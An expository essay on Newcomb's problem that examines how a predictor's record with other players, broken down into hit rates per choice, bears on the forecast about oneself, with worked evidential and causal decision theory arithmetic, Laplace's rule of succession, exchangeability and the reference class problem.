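# Learning how a predictor will treat you from its record with other people

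## The choice, the predictor and its record

In some decision problems, a predictor, such as a person or a machine, forecasts what you will choose and acts on the forecast before you choose. If the predictor has already dealt with other people, you may know its record, which consists of its forecasts about them and what they went on to do. How much you can learn from the record about the forecast made for you is a question in probability, while what you should then do is a question in decision theory, the study of rational choice. Philosophers have worked on both questions mostly through one thought experiment, Newcomb's problem.

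The physicist William Newcomb, of the Livermore laboratory in California, invented Newcomb's problem. Benford (2010), who wrote several papers with Newcomb, recalls that Newcomb meant it as a test of his own ideas. The philosopher Robert Nozick first discussed it in print in 1969. Readers of *Scientific American* learned of it in July 1973 and sent many letters. The columnist Martin Gardner let Nozick answer them in *Reflections on Newcomb's problem*.

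Two boxes are in front of you. One is transparent and holds $1,000. The other is opaque and holds either $1,000,000 or nothing. You may take only the opaque box ("one-boxing") or take both ("two-boxing"), and you keep whatever money is inside. The predictor has already forecast your choice. It put the million in the opaque box if it predicted you would take only that box, and left the box empty if it predicted you would take both. You know all these rules but not the forecast.

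| | Predictor expected one box | Predictor expected two boxes |
|---|---|---|
| You take one box | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| You take both boxes | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

Two-boxing pays $1,000 more than one-boxing in each column of the table, so you do better by taking both boxes whatever the predictor did yesterday. This is the dominance argument. But if the predictor is accurate, its forecast will probably match your choice, in which case one-boxing pays $1,000,000 and two-boxing pays $1,000. Nozick called this the expected-utility argument. In Gardner's column he set out a second table for it, with the columns "predicts correctly" and "predicts incorrectly". Neither choice dominates in that table, because one-boxing pays more when the forecast is right and two-boxing pays more when it is wrong.

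Neal (2026), in *When to Take One Box, When to Take Two*, states conditions that most writers leave out and that keep the puzzle from becoming an easier one. The predictor is part of the physical world and cannot see the future. You have ample time to think after the predictor has filled the boxes, since earlier thinking might have causally influenced the prediction. You play once, and you care only about the money from that game. Neal adds that the players must differ from one another, because if everyone were perfectly rational, they would all make the same choice and predicting it would be trivial.

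Nozick added a rule that the predictor leaves the opaque box empty if it expects you to decide by a coin toss or some other chance event. Neal finds this rule unmotivated and likens it to withholding the million from anyone whose deliberation involves logarithms.

### The grounds for trusting the predictor

If you have no reason to think the predictor is any good, you should take both boxes, and there is no puzzle. In his 1969 essay, Nozick gives you a reason by describing the predictor's record. It has often predicted your own choices correctly and, so far as you know, has never got one wrong. It has also been right many times about other people who faced these same boxes, and many of those people resemble you. Nozick doesn't give a percentage for its accuracy or explain how it works. He says one could tell a longer story, and asks the reader to suppose that all this leads you to believe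 the prediction about you is almost certainly correct.

In this history, the predictor's successes with you come from other kinds of choice, since you have not faced the boxes before, and its successes with the boxes come from other people. Each set of successes provides evidence that the other lacks. A predictor that has read you correctly for years might still do badly on an odd puzzle about boxes, and one that has handled the puzzle well might never have met anyone who thinks as you do. Nozick kept both sets when he restated the problem for Gardner's readers, but he replaced the remark about similarity with a possible explanation of how the being makes its predictions. It could be a graduate student from another planet who measures the state of people's brains to check a theory of human psychology.

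Later writers have usually trimmed the evidence further. Slate's *Thinking Inside the Boxes* (2002) mentions only the predictor's past success with you. More often, writers leave out your own history with the predictor. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's telling, you have watched the predictor play a thousand games against people like you, some of whom took one box and some both, and it was right every time. Arbital's *Newcomb's Problem* has a predictor called Omega that never plays with the same person twice, so its record cannot include a game with you. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* (2008) replaces Nozick's "enormous confidence" with a history of being correct 90 percent of the time, a figure chosen for later calculations.

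These changes are harmless for many purposes, but they alter the evidence you have. In Nozick's original, even if you doubt that the other players resemble you, you can still rely on the predictor's long record of correctly predicting your own choices. In Yudkowsky's version, the predictor has been right a thousand times out of a thousand, but always about other people, so you have to assume that they are "people like you" to get a probability for yourself.

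### What to believe and what to choose

That further step is part of the belief question, which is how probable it is that the forecast about you is right, given that you take one box, and given that you take two. These two probabilities are your own-case hit rates. Once you have them, the choice question is which option you should take, given those probabilities.

People easily confuse the question of how reliable the predictor is with the question of which choice to make. Many of the readers who wrote to Gardner's column in favour of taking one box thought they could refute the dominance argument by pointing out that the predictor would have foreseen the choice of anyone who accepted it, and that such a person would get only $1,000. Nozick replied that this is too simple, because the proponent of the dominance argument already believes he will get only $1,000 and still thinks it best to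 take both boxes. He and the one-boxer may agree completely about how reliable the predictor is and still disagree about what to choose.

People can also agree about how to choose but disagree about the predictor. Someone might accept every principle the one-boxer relies on but think that, in her own case, the forecast is no better than a coin toss. She will then take both boxes, which is the right choice by the one-boxer's own calculation.

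One of the letters, from William Bamberger, an economist at Wayne State University, bears on both questions. He complained that one-boxers compare the average winnings of two groups of people instead of the payoffs that one individual faces. Part of this complaint concerns belief, since a group average need not hold for each member of the group. The other part would still apply even if you knew the predictor's exact hit rates in your own case. Nozick answered that the difficulty lies in how to compute the probabilities for an individual. He also asked whether one should use probabilities that differ with the act at all when the act doesn't affect what is in the box.

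Neal uses different notation for an outside observer's probabilities and for yours as the player. The observer relies on objective information, such as the frequencies in past episodes, while you know much more. You may know that you live in Paris, have a headache, hated your decision theory course, or feel a first inclination towards one box. Neal counts a case as a Newcomb problem only if none of this extra knowledge should rationally move your probability more than slightly from the observer's.

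This is a reasonable way to define the thought experiment, but it means that the usual form of the problem settles the belief question by stipulation. Someone with an actual record has no such guarantee. Neal notes that the requirement is harder to believe in when the predictor is only fairly good. At 90 percent accuracy, you might suspect that some peculiarity puts you among the 10 percent it gets wrong, but at 99.99 percent you would have to think yourself very unusual to expect to be an exception.

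### The arithmetic for a single accuracy

Suppose you think the forecast about you is correct with probability R whichever option you take. The probability could differ between the options, but using a single R simplifies the calculation. Assume too that each extra dollar is worth as much to you as the last.

Evidential decision theory (EDT) is the view that you should choose the act whose performance would be the best news about the outcome. To value an act, you weight each payoff by its probability given that you perform the act:

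Value of one-boxing = R × $1,000,000 + (1 − R) × $0

Value of two-boxing = (1 − R) × $1,001,000 + R × $1,000 = $1,000 + (1 − R) × $1,000,000

With R = 0.9, one-boxing has an expected value of $900,000 and two-boxing $101,000. One-boxing has the higher value when R × $2,000,000 > $1,001,000, so EDT favours one box whenever R exceeds 0.5005. At R = 0.6, the values are $600,000 and $401,000. At R = 0.5, the case of the woman who thinks her forecast is a coin toss, they are $500,000 and $501,000, so EDT favours taking both boxes.

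The threshold is so close to one half because the prize in the opaque box is a thousand times the sum in the transparent one. In general, the threshold is one half plus half the ratio of the small sum to the large one, so if the prize were only ten times the small sum, R would have to exceed 0.55. Many of Gardner's correspondents calculated the .5005 threshold themselves and saw no further problem. Nozick observed that they were treating utility as linear in money, and that the threshold would otherwise be different. He disagreed with the political scientist William Riker's suggestion that different attitudes to money could explain the whole dispute, since two people who disagree about the boxes might make identical choices among ordinary gambles.

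Causal decision theory (CDT) is the view that you should choose the act with the best expected effects, holding fixed whatever the act cannot influence. Your choice cannot influence what the predictor has already put in the opaque box. So you use one probability, q, that the million is there, and you use the same q for both acts:

Value of one-boxing = q × $1,000,000

Value of two-boxing = q × $1,001,000 + (1 − q) × $1,000 = q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

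The second value is $1,000 higher for every q. Your opinion of the predictor helps determine q. If R is 0.9 and you think there is a 20 percent chance that you will one-box, then q is 0.2 × 0.9 + 0.8 × 0.1, or 0.26, and the two values are $260,000 and $261,000. Changing R or your guess about yourself moves both values by the same amount. CDT therefore favours two boxes at every R, and the two theories conflict when R is above 0.5005. Under functional decision theory (FDT), a more recent rival, you choose as if you were setting the output of your decision procedure wherever that procedure runs or a predictor models it. In the standard problem, this usually means taking one box.

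Nozick presumed that at an accuracy of 0.6 all of us would take both boxes, and he called it crucial that the predictor be almost certain to be correct. Neal, who defends two-boxing in realistic cases, believes Nozick was mistaken and that many people would take one box even at 0.6. Both men are guessing how other people would choose. The arithmetic has no threshold near certainty, though, and the literature has moved towards lower figures. Neal cites several writers who accept 90 percent.

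### How people divide

Nozick reported that almost everyone he asked found the answer obvious, but that they split almost evenly over what it was. Newcomb would have taken one box. Benford says Newcomb's reason was "why fight a God-like being?" Of the first 148 letters to *Scientific American* from readers who tried to resolve the paradox, 89 favoured one box and 37 favoured both. The other 22 recommended cheating or objected to the problem.

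Professional philosophers lean slightly the other way. In the 2020 survey, according to PhilPapers' *Survey Results*, 39.0% accepted or leaned towards two boxes and 31.2% towards one, while most of the rest gave some other answer. Those figures cover 1,071 respondents; another 714 skipped the question or said they were not familiar enough with it. *2020 PhilPapers Survey Results*, which breaks down the same data by field, reports a much stronger lean among decision theorists, with 73% for two boxes and 21% for one, though there were only 48 of them.

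All these figures concern the choice question. The survey asked "one box or two boxes?" and gave no accuracy for the predictor. A philosopher who is quite sure the predictor has read her correctly, but takes both boxes because their contents can no longer change, counts as a two-boxer. So does one who would take only one box if he thought the predictor's success with other people extended to him.

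## What a record of correct predictions measures

You need to know what a predictor's record measures before you can judge whether its success with other people carries over to you. "It was right 95 percent of the time" can describe different measures. It may refer to overall accuracy, which is the share of all the predictor's forecasts that came true. It may refer to two hit rates, where r1 is the share of one-boxers whose choice the predictor foresaw and r2 is the same share for two-boxers. Or it may refer to the reverse rates, which are the share of people the predictor expected to take one box who did so, and the share of those it expected to take two who did so.

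Suppose 1,000 people have played, of whom 950 took two boxes and 50 took one. The predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone without examining anyone, so it has been right 950 times, an overall accuracy of 95 percent. But r2 is 1 and r1 is 0, because it was wrong about all 50 one-boxers, who got nothing.

Suppose the same 1,000 people face a predictor that studies each player and correctly predicts 90% of the one-boxers and 90% of the two-boxers.

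| | Forecast one box | Forecast two boxes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Took one box | 45 | 5 | 50 |
| Took two boxes | 95 | 855 | 950 |

This predictor made 100 mistakes and the machine made 50, so the predictor's overall accuracy is lower, at 90 percent. But it is much better at telling one-boxers from two-boxers. Among its players, 90 percent of one-boxers found the million, compared with 10 percent of two-boxers.

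The predictor was right far more often when it predicted two-boxing than when it predicted one-boxing. Of the 860 people it predicted would take two boxes, 855 did, or more than 99 percent. Of the 140 it predicted would take one box, only 45 did, or 32 percent. This is because there were 950 two-boxers and only 50 one-boxers, so the 10 percent of two-boxers it misjudged, 95 people, outnumbered all the one-boxers.

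EDT uses the hit rates because it weights each payoff by its probability given the act. *What Nozick Did for Decision Theory* credits the philosopher Richard Jeffrey with the framework for this, which adds to the table of payoffs a second table giving the probability of each state given each act. The hit rates go in the second table. The reverse rates would be more useful to a spectator who had seen the forecast and wanted to bet on what the player would do.

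Even very good reverse rates can mislead a player. Over 10,000 games, a predictor could forecast one box 20 times and be right 19 times, and forecast two boxes 9,980 times and be right 9,481 times. Exactly 95 percent of each kind of forecast would have come true. But 518 people would have taken one box (the 19 it foresaw and the 499 it didn't), so r1 would be 19 in 518, or less than 4 percent. A player who knew only the 95 percent figure could take one box expecting the predictor to have foreseen it, when it probably hadn't.

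### Levi's objection

Describing the predictor only as highly accurate may leave out the numbers that determine the answer. The philosopher Isaac Levi made this objection in *Newcomb's many problems* (1978, first published in 1975). By Neal's account, Levi took the usual statement of the problem to mean that the overall probability of a correct forecast is close to 1. One of the two hit rates can still be well below 1 if many more people choose one way than the other. Since EDT needs the hit rates, Levi concluded that the problem as stated has no determinate solution.

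The machine that always forecasts two boxes is the extreme case of what Levi had in mind. How much the hit rates can differ from the overall accuracy depends on the proportion of one-boxers. If a predictor is wrong about 5 percent of all players, at worst those players are all one-boxers. If half the players are one-boxers, r1 can't be lower than 90 percent. If a fifth are, it can't be lower than 75 percent. It can fall to zero only if one-boxers make up a twentieth of the players or fewer. Nozick found people almost evenly split, and the PhilPapers respondents who picked a side were not far from even, so among players like these an overall accuracy of 95 percent would come close to meeting the puzzle's requirements.

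Neal replies that it is natural to require a high hit rate for each choice, because this measures the predictor's skill regardless of how many people choose each way. For simplicity, he stipulates one probability R for both groups, and he notes that the philosopher James Joyce lets the two rates differ. This seems right as a reading of the thought experiment, since nobody who tells the story means a machine that makes the same forecast every time. But the reply depends on stipulating the hit rates, and someone with a real record can't stipulate how often the predictor was right about one-boxers. Neal himself remarks that a predictor that simply forecasts the likelier choice for each type of person would have equal hit rates only by coincidence. Levi's point therefore still holds as advice to ask for the results broken down by choice.

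Levi's objection is what Maitzen and Wilson call a "no-box" reply, because it faults the question instead of recommending a choice. They defend a more radical version, arguing that a hidden regress prevents anyone from setting up the problem at all, however reliable the predictor is. Breaking down the predictor's record would not resolve that regress.

*What does Newcomb's paradox teach us?* (2009), by David Wolpert and Gregory Benford, also treats the problem as incompletely specified, but for a different reason. On one reading, the predictor has a fixed hit rate above one half for each choice. On the other, the choice is probabilistically independent of the forecast, so knowing the forecast would not help you predict the choice. Wolpert and Benford prove in an appendix that the two readings are incompatible unless one of the choices has probability zero.

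In the table above, where both hit rates are 0.9, the ratio of one-boxers to two-boxers is 50 to 950 among all players. Among people forecast to take one box it is 45 to 95, which is nine times higher. Among people forecast to take two boxes it is 5 to 855, which is one-ninth of the ratio for all players. The forecast would be uninformative only if these ratios were equal, and with these hit rates that happens only when all players take one box or all take two.

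Neal answers that the independence reading leaves out the defining feature of the problem, which is that the predictor has some skill. He adds that a forecast can be statistically related to a choice without the choice affecting it. Both points seem correct. The exception in the proof matters because if every player makes the same choice, a predictor can have a perfect record even if its forecasts don't distinguish one player from another.

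### The condition for taking one box

With two hit rates in place of one, the arithmetic of the last section needs only a small change. Write M for the large sum, K for the small one, and treat the hit rates in the record as your own for the time being:

Value of one-boxing = r1 × M

Value of two-boxing = (1 − r2) × M + K

One-boxing has the higher value when r1 × M > (1 − r2) × M + K. Dividing by M and moving r2 to the left gives the general condition:

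r1 + r2 > 1 + K/M

With the usual sums, K/M is 0.001, so the two hit rates must total more than 1.001. If the two rates are equal, each must exceed 0.5005, the threshold that Gardner's correspondents found.

The condition is easier to understand as r1 − (1 − r2) > K/M, where r1 is the share of one-boxers who found the million and 1 − r2 is the share of two-boxers who did. EDT favours one box whenever the first share exceeds the second by more than a tenth of a percentage point. This holds even if the predictor is not good in any ordinary sense, as the third row of this table shows.

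| Predictor | r1 | r2 | Sum | Value of one-boxing | Value of two-boxing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always forecasts two boxes | 0 | 1 | 1 | $0 | $1,000 |
| Right about nine in ten of each group | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.8 | $900,000 | $101,000 |
| Right in 95% of each kind of forecast (the 10,000 games) | 0.037 | 0.9999 | 1.037 | $36,680 | $1,105 |
| Tosses a fair coin | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | $500,000 | $501,000 |

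More than 96 percent of one-boxers in the 10,000 games got nothing, but EDT still favours one-boxing by a wide margin because two-boxers got the million even less often.

The two hit rates sum to exactly 1 for the machine, the coin and any other predictor whose forecasts are unrelated to the choices. If such a predictor forecasts one box for a random 30 percent of players, it will be right for 30 percent of the one-boxers and 70 percent of the two-boxers. The amount by which the sum exceeds 1 measures how closely the forecasts track the choices. Overall accuracy measures this only when the record has equal numbers of one-boxers and two-boxers. It is then the average of the two hit rates, so doubling it gives their sum, and Levi's missing numbers don't affect which option EDT favours.

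### How much a finite record proves

A hit rate describes past results, and a short run of successes may be luck. In Arbital's version of Newcomb's problem, Omega has run 67 experiments without an error. Yudkowsky's essay *Newcomb's Problem and Regret of Rationality* has 100 correct predictions, and his other version has a thousand. None of these records proves that the predictor is infallible, and what you can conclude from them depends partly on what you believed before you saw them.

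The traditional way to turn such a run into a probability is the rule of succession, due to the mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace. Suppose that the predictor has some fixed but unknown hit rate r, that each forecast is an independent trial at that rate, and that at the outset you regard every value of r between 0 and 1 as equally likely. This last assumption is a uniform prior. A predictor with hit rate r gets n forecasts right in a row with probability rⁿ, so after n successes you should weight each possible rate in proportion to rⁿ. The probability that the next forecast is right is the average of r under those weights:

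∫ rⁿ⁺¹ dr ÷ ∫ rⁿ dr = [1/(n + 2)] ÷ [1/(n + 1)] = (n + 1)/(n + 2)

where both integrals run from 0 to 1. If there have been h hits in n trials, the same reasoning gives (h + 1)/(n + 2). You arrive at this figure if you add one imaginary hit and one imaginary miss to the record and then take the share of hits.

After 67 successes in 67 trials, the probability is 68/69, or about 98.6 percent. After 100 in 100 it is 101/102, or 99.0 percent, and after 1,000 in 1,000 it is 1001/1002, or 99.9 percent. You would still be unsure of the underlying hit rate. After 67 successes you could be 95 percent confident that it is above 95.7 percent, and after 1,000, above 99.7 percent. This uncertainty doesn't affect the decision, because the expected values depend only on the average hit rate.

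Somebody more sceptical might start out fairly sure that the predictor is guessing, as if she had already watched it get 50 forecasts right and 50 wrong. After 67 straight successes her probability for the next one is 117/167, or 70 percent, and after a thousand it is 1050/1100, or 95 percent. Her estimate after 67 successes is well below Laplace's, but EDT still recommends the same choice. Her first success raises her probability to 51/101, or 0.50495, which is already over the threshold of 0.5005 if she uses that probability for both choices. If the prize were only ten times the small sum, the threshold would be 0.55 and she would need twelve successes in a row.

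One correct forecast could justify giving up $1,000 mainly because the prize is so large, but the calculation also uses one hit rate for both choices, and so counts a success with a two-boxer as evidence about one-boxers. To estimate the hit rates separately, you have to divide the record by choice. Suppose Omega predicted all 67 players correctly, and 64 of them took two boxes and 3 took one. The rule of succession then gives 65/66 for r2, but only 4/5 for r1, which rests on three people. The sum is about 1.78, still well above 1.001, but a player who had put her chance of being foreseen as a one-boxer at 98.6 percent would have been overconfident.

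### When everyone made the same choice

In the extreme case, a thousand people have played, all took two boxes, and the predictor was right every time. Perhaps they all reasoned alike, or somebody selected the players in a way that kept one-boxers out. You then have excellent evidence about r2 but no direct evidence about r1, because nobody has taken one box.

What you believe about r1 will then come from your prior, and reasonable-looking priors disagree wildly:

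- If you think of r1 and r2 as separate quantities, each with its own uniform prior, r1 stays at 1/2. The value of one-boxing is $500,000 and that of two-boxing is about $2,000.
- If you think the predictor has a single level of skill that covers both choices, as in Neal's stipulation, the two-boxers count as evidence about one-boxers too. You put r1 at 1001/1002, and one-boxing is worth about $999,000.
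- If you think the predictor is a machine that always forecasts two boxes, r1 is 0 and one-boxing is worth nothing.

More data of the same kind can't distinguish the constant machine from a predictor that never makes a mistake about anyone. Both were certain to produce the thousand successes, so the record leaves their relative probabilities unchanged, as would a record of a million such games. A single game with a one-boxer would distinguish them.

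EDT still gives a verdict in the meantime. Suppose the machine is either a flawless predictor, with probability p, or a constant one that always forecasts two boxes. Then r2 is 1 and r1 is p, so EDT favors taking one box when p > 0.001. You would need to be more than 99.9 percent sure that the machine is constant for EDT to favor taking both. At p = 0.1, one-boxing is worth $100,000 and two-boxing $1,000. The same threshold holds in the mirror image, where everyone took one box and found the million. A machine that always forecasts one box also fits that record, and a two-boxer facing it would collect $1,001,000.

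If everyone in the record took both boxes, a thousand correct predictions give no evidence about what happens to people who take one. The recommendation to take one box then depends almost entirely on the size of the prize and a guess about the machine. Someone whose guess was p = 0.0005 would take both boxes on the same evidence, and you could not use the record to show her that she is wrong.

### A stated record in an experiment

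People have made real choices based on a stated record of predictions. The psychologists Eldar Shafir and Amos Tversky described one such experiment in *Thinking through uncertainty* (1992). They were mainly studying whether people choose differently in the Prisoner's Dilemma when they don't know the other player's move. In this game, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if neither betrays than if both do. After several dozen questions about such games, each of the 40 participants got a bonus problem with two boxes, one holding 20 points and the other holding either 250 points or nothing.

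The participants read that a program recently developed at MIT had analysed their earlier answers and already predicted their choice. They also read that, so far, 92 percent of the people who took one box had found the 250 points in it, compared with 17 percent of those who took both.

This is the right form for such a report because it separates the results by choice. The hit rates are 0.92 for one-boxers and 0.83 for two-boxers. Their sum is 1.75, well above the threshold for one-boxing of 1 + K/M = 1 + 20/250 = 1.08. One-boxing has an expected value of 230 points and two-boxing 62.5, so EDT clearly favours one box. The participants did not learn how many people the percentages covered. Correct predictions for 11 of 12 one-boxers and 5 of 6 two-boxers would round to the same figures. The rule of succession would then give hit rates of about 0.86 and 0.75, so EDT would still favour one box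 with a record of only eighteen people.

Of the 40 participants, 26 (65 percent) took one box and 14 took both. *The Implicit Decision Theory of Non-Philosophers* reports that Shafir and Tversky saw no grounds for taking one box without backward causation. They attributed the 65 percent to "quasi-magical thinking", in which people act as if they held a magical belief that they would not endorse if asked. An evidential decision theorist would reject their premise, because EDT treats the stated hit rates as grounds for taking one box. In the paper's own two studies of non-philosophers, a majority chose one box in the first and two boxes in the second. The paper suggests that the second study did more to stop people from thinking that their choice could affect the earlier prediction. If so, some people who take one box are responding to how they think the predictor gets its results, and not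 only to its hit rates.

Shafir and Tversky invented the MIT program and its record. The participants seem to have believed in the program, but Neal doubts their choices reveal much about a proper Newcomb problem. Only about a dollar was at stake, the session took about 40 minutes, and the experiment does not show whether the participants thought the program's accuracy applied to them in particular.

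Shafir and Tversky also checked whether a real program could have predicted people's choices from their earlier answers. A simple rule based on those answers would have correctly predicted 70 percent of the one-boxers and 71 percent of the two-boxers. Its overall accuracy would have been about 70 percent, hardly better than the 65 percent from forecasting one box for everybody. But its hit rates add up to 1.41, well above the 1.08 needed, while those of the constant forecast add up to exactly 1.

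Neal warns that these percentages are probably too high, because Shafir and Tversky chose the rule using the same 40 people on whom they then scored it. With enough old answers to search through, some rule will match the choices fairly well by chance. Scoring the rule on 40 new participants would have been a fair test. The 71 percent is also only ten people out of fourteen. The rule of succession can account for the small sample but not for the search, because it assumes the predictor's method was fixed before the forecasts began.

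## Whether you belong with the people in the record

A record may be long, cover plenty of people who took each option, and come from a predictor that fixed its method in advance, but it is still a record of other people. After a thousand successes, the rule of succession gives a probability of 1001/1002 that the next forecast is right, but only if you assume that the next forecast has the same hit rate as the earlier ones. If the next forecast is about you, you need a reason to assume this.

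### Exchangeability

In the 1930s, the mathematician Bruno de Finetti worked out what you have to believe for this step to be sound. Cases are exchangeable for you if your probability for a pattern of results depends only on how many hits and misses it contains, and not on whose they are. With three players, you would think hit-hit-miss exactly as likely as miss-hit-hit. De Finetti proved that anyone who treats an endless series of forecasts in this way has the same probabilities as someone who believes in a fixed but unknown hit rate r, with each forecast an independent trial at that rate:

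P(a given sequence with h hits in n forecasts) = ∫ rʰ(1 − r)ⁿ⁻ʰ dF(r)

Here F is your initial opinion about r, spread over the values from 0 to 1. A uniform F gives Laplace's rule.

To learn from the record how the predictor will treat you, you have to count yourself as part of the series. This means that, before seeing any results, you wouldn't mind swapping places with any of the thousand players in it. If you think you are harder to predict than player 412, you are not exchangeable with him, and his result is weaker evidence about yours than about player 413's.

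EDT uses a separate hit rate for each choice, so you have to judge both that you will be like the other one-boxers if you take one box and that you will be like the other two-boxers if you take two. De Finetti called this partial exchangeability. One of these judgements may be harder to accept than the other. A woman who has argued for two-boxing all her life could still take one box on a whim, but most of the one-boxers in the record may have meant to do so all along. She might then accept the record's hit rate for two-boxers, r2, as her own and put her hit rate for one-boxing, r1, much lower than the record's.

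You can be exchangeable with the other players without resembling them. You may know that you are the only one with a headache and still treat yourself like the rest, if you have no reason to think that headaches matter. If the predictor is mediocre, you could also argue that a headache is as likely to make you easier to read as harder. That argument fails when the record is perfect, because a difference that matters can then only lower the predictor's hit rate on you. The reduction may still be small. If you see a 5 percent chance that your headache reduces the predictor to guessing, its hit rate on you falls from 99.9 percent to about 97.4 percent.

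### The reference class problem

You belong to many groups, and the predictor may have a different hit rate in each. If you think of probabilities as frequencies, you have to decide which group's rate to use. This is the reference class problem. The philosopher Hans Reichenbach, who held that probabilities are frequencies, advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics are available.

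Suppose you are a left-handed philosopher, and the record breaks down like this:

| Class | One-boxers correctly predicted | Two-boxers correctly predicted | Sum of hit rates |
|---|---|---|---|
| All players | 450 of 500 | 450 of 500 | 1.80 |
| Philosophers | 6 of 12 | 14 of 28 | 1.00 |
| Left-handed philosophers | 2 of 2 | 3 of 3 | 2.00 |

Suppose you are a left-handed philosopher playing the game. If you use the figures as they stand, EDT favours one box when you count yourself as a player, two boxes when you count yourself as a philosopher, and one box when you count yourself as a left-handed philosopher. On Reichenbach's advice, you would probably use the figures for philosophers. There are only forty of them, but a predictor that was 90 percent accurate for philosophers would almost never do this badly. The record for the five left-handers is much weaker evidence, since a predictor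 that was guessing would get all five right one time in 32.

His advice doesn't settle how many cases make statistics reliable, and ignoring the left-handers altogether would be wasteful. You could start by counting the philosophers' results as, say, 20 hits and 20 misses for each choice, and then add the left-handers. The hit rates become 22/42 and 23/43, which total 1.06. That is enough for one-boxing at the usual payoffs, but if the large sum is only ten times the small one, the total has to exceed 1.1.

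Hájek (2007), in *The reference class problem is your problem too*, argues that you can't avoid the problem just by treating a probability about one person as a degree of belief. A theory that requires only that your beliefs be consistent with each other does avoid it, but leaves unclear why those beliefs should guide your choices. A theory that also requires your beliefs to match known frequencies has to specify which ones. Devanesan (2023), in *The Reference Class Problem and Probabilities in the Individual Case*, makes a similar objection to Jonathan Fuller's proposal that doctors treat probabilities for individual patients as degrees of belief. A doctor who follows the proposal still has to decide which objective considerations should determine the belief.

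Narrowing the reference class until it contains only you doesn't help. *The Specific Evidence Rule* objects that a class with one member is no longer general, and generality was the point of using a class. In Newcomb's problem, such a class would also contain no results until you had chosen. *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale* argues that statistical methods can efficiently minimise the problem across many individuals, though they can't solve it for any one of them. That could be enough for an insurer covering ten thousand players, but not for you, because you play only once.

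### Beliefs about a player and beliefs about yourself

Henry Kyburg built a theory of probability around the choice of reference class. In his theory, the frequency in a class gives you the probability for a single case only if the case is a random member of the class relative to what you know. Roughly, you must know nothing that gives you a better reason to use another class. In *Acts and Conditional Probabilities* (1980), he took up Newcomb's problem, where the case is your own act, and considered what you know, not only what causes what. In *Powers* (1988), he distinguished causal from epistemic uncertainty in choice. Your uncertainty about a box that the predictor has already filled is epistemic.

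A spectator may well be able to treat your act as a random member of the class of players' acts. You know more than the spectator, including the reasons you are weighing, and one of those reasons may be the record itself. The first player had no record to read, and the tenth had only nine games. If you take one box because a thousand forecasts came true, you are acting on a reason that the early one-boxers didn't have. A list of results by date would show whether the predictor did any worse once players knew how well it had done.

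In *Rational Decision and Causality* (1982), Eells distinguishes two beliefs that are easy to confuse. The first is that if a randomly chosen player takes one box, the predictor probably foresaw it. The second is that the same is true of a particular decision-maker, given everything he knows about himself. You can be very confident of the first and still reject the second, just as you can know that 95 percent of students pass an exam and doubt that you will, because you haven't opened the book.

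EDT uses your belief about yourself. Eells holds that an act is rational only relative to the agent's information, and that an agent has more information about himself than about someone drawn at random. In *Newcomb's paradox*, a chapter of his book, he argues that someone can choose by conditional probabilities, as EDT requires, and still take both boxes. This is possible only if the predictor's hit rates for that person total no more than 1.001, whatever its record with other people. Eells's argument depends on what deliberation reveals to you about yourself.

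Arif Ahmed, who defends EDT in *Evidence, Decision and Causality* (2014), claims that nobody facing Newcomb's problem has evidence that relevantly sets him apart from the other players. Everyone has some evidence that sets him apart, such as his address and his childhood memories, but Ahmed claims that none of it bears on whether the predictor is right about him.

This claim has some support, because the other players also knew things about themselves that the predictor hadn't asked about, and some of them surely felt they would surprise it. Suppose 300 of the thousand said so beforehand, and the predictor was right about all 300. You could then be 95 percent confident, in the usual statistical sense, that it is right about more than 99 percent of people who feel this way. Your own feeling of being an exception would therefore be very weak evidence that you are one.

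But this argument covers only the kinds of private knowledge that earlier players had. As a description of the thought experiment, Ahmed's claim is close to the condition on private knowledge in Neal's definition of a Newcomb problem. Neal would still count a case as a Newcomb problem if his conditions failed for a few unusual players, as long as they held for most players and for "you". With a real record, you can't assume that you aren't one of the unusual players.

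José Luis Bermúdez, whom Neal quotes, has a challenge for those who think the problem threatens evidential approaches. They must describe a case in full and explain how a rational person could come to have the conditional probabilities it requires. Such an explanation consists of a record and a reason to apply it to yourself.

### When the predictor can't read everyone

You may be unsure whether you are an exception, and a simple model shows how much this uncertainty matters. Suppose the predictor is always right about some people, whom we can call readable, and does no better than a coin toss with the rest. Let p be your probability that you are readable, and assume it is the same whichever option you take. If you are readable, the forecast is certainly right, and if not, it is right half the time, so each of your own hit rates is:

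p × 1 + (1 − p) × 0.5 = 0.5 + 0.5p

The two hit rates total 1 + p. For EDT to favour one-boxing, this total must exceed 1 + K/M, so p must exceed K/M. That threshold is 0.001 at the standard payoffs and 0.1 if the large sum is only ten times the small one. The following table gives the value of one-boxing first and the value of two-boxing second.

| p | Own-case hit rate | Large sum $1,000,000 | Large sum $10,000 |
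|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.5005 | $500,500 / $500,500 | $5,005 / $5,995 |
| 0.05 | 0.525 | $525,000 / $476,000 | $5,250 / $5,750 |
| 0.1 | 0.55 | $550,000 / $451,000 | $5,500 / $5,500 |
| 0.5 | 0.75 | $750,000 / $251,000 | $7,500 / $3,500 |

At the standard payoffs, then, EDT recommends one box unless you are at least 99.9 percent sure that you are an exception. This result doesn't depend on the coin toss, because the total is still 1 + p if the predictor forecasts two boxes for everyone it can't read, or guesses in any other way that is unrelated to their choices.

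If the predictor instead always gets the exceptions wrong, each of your hit rates is p, and EDT favours one box only when p is above 0.5005. A predictor can tend to be wrong about you. In the online discussion *Newcomb’s Problem standard positions*, a commenter quotes the claim in Marion Ledwig's dissertation that the predictor need only be a little better than chance, so a friend who knows you well would do. The commenter replies that you could ask another friend who knows you equally well what you will do, and then do the opposite. If the two friends agree nine times in ten, the first will be wrong about you nine times in ten, however well he has predicted everyone else. Another commenter points out that the first friend could still be right if he foresaw both the trick and the second friend's answer.

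### How many exceptions a perfect record allows

A thousand successes in a row rule out a large group of unreadable people, but not a small one. If a share u of the population is unreadable, a randomly chosen player has a probability of u/2 of being both unreadable and wrongly predicted. The probability of a thousand successes is therefore:

(1 − u/2)¹⁰⁰⁰

If u, the share of people who are unreadable, is about 0.006, or one person in 167, the chance of a perfect record over a thousand games is 5 percent. At the usual 5 percent level of significance, a perfect record of that length is therefore compatible with up to about that share of people being unreadable. For Omega's 67 games in Arbital's version, the share is 8.7 percent.

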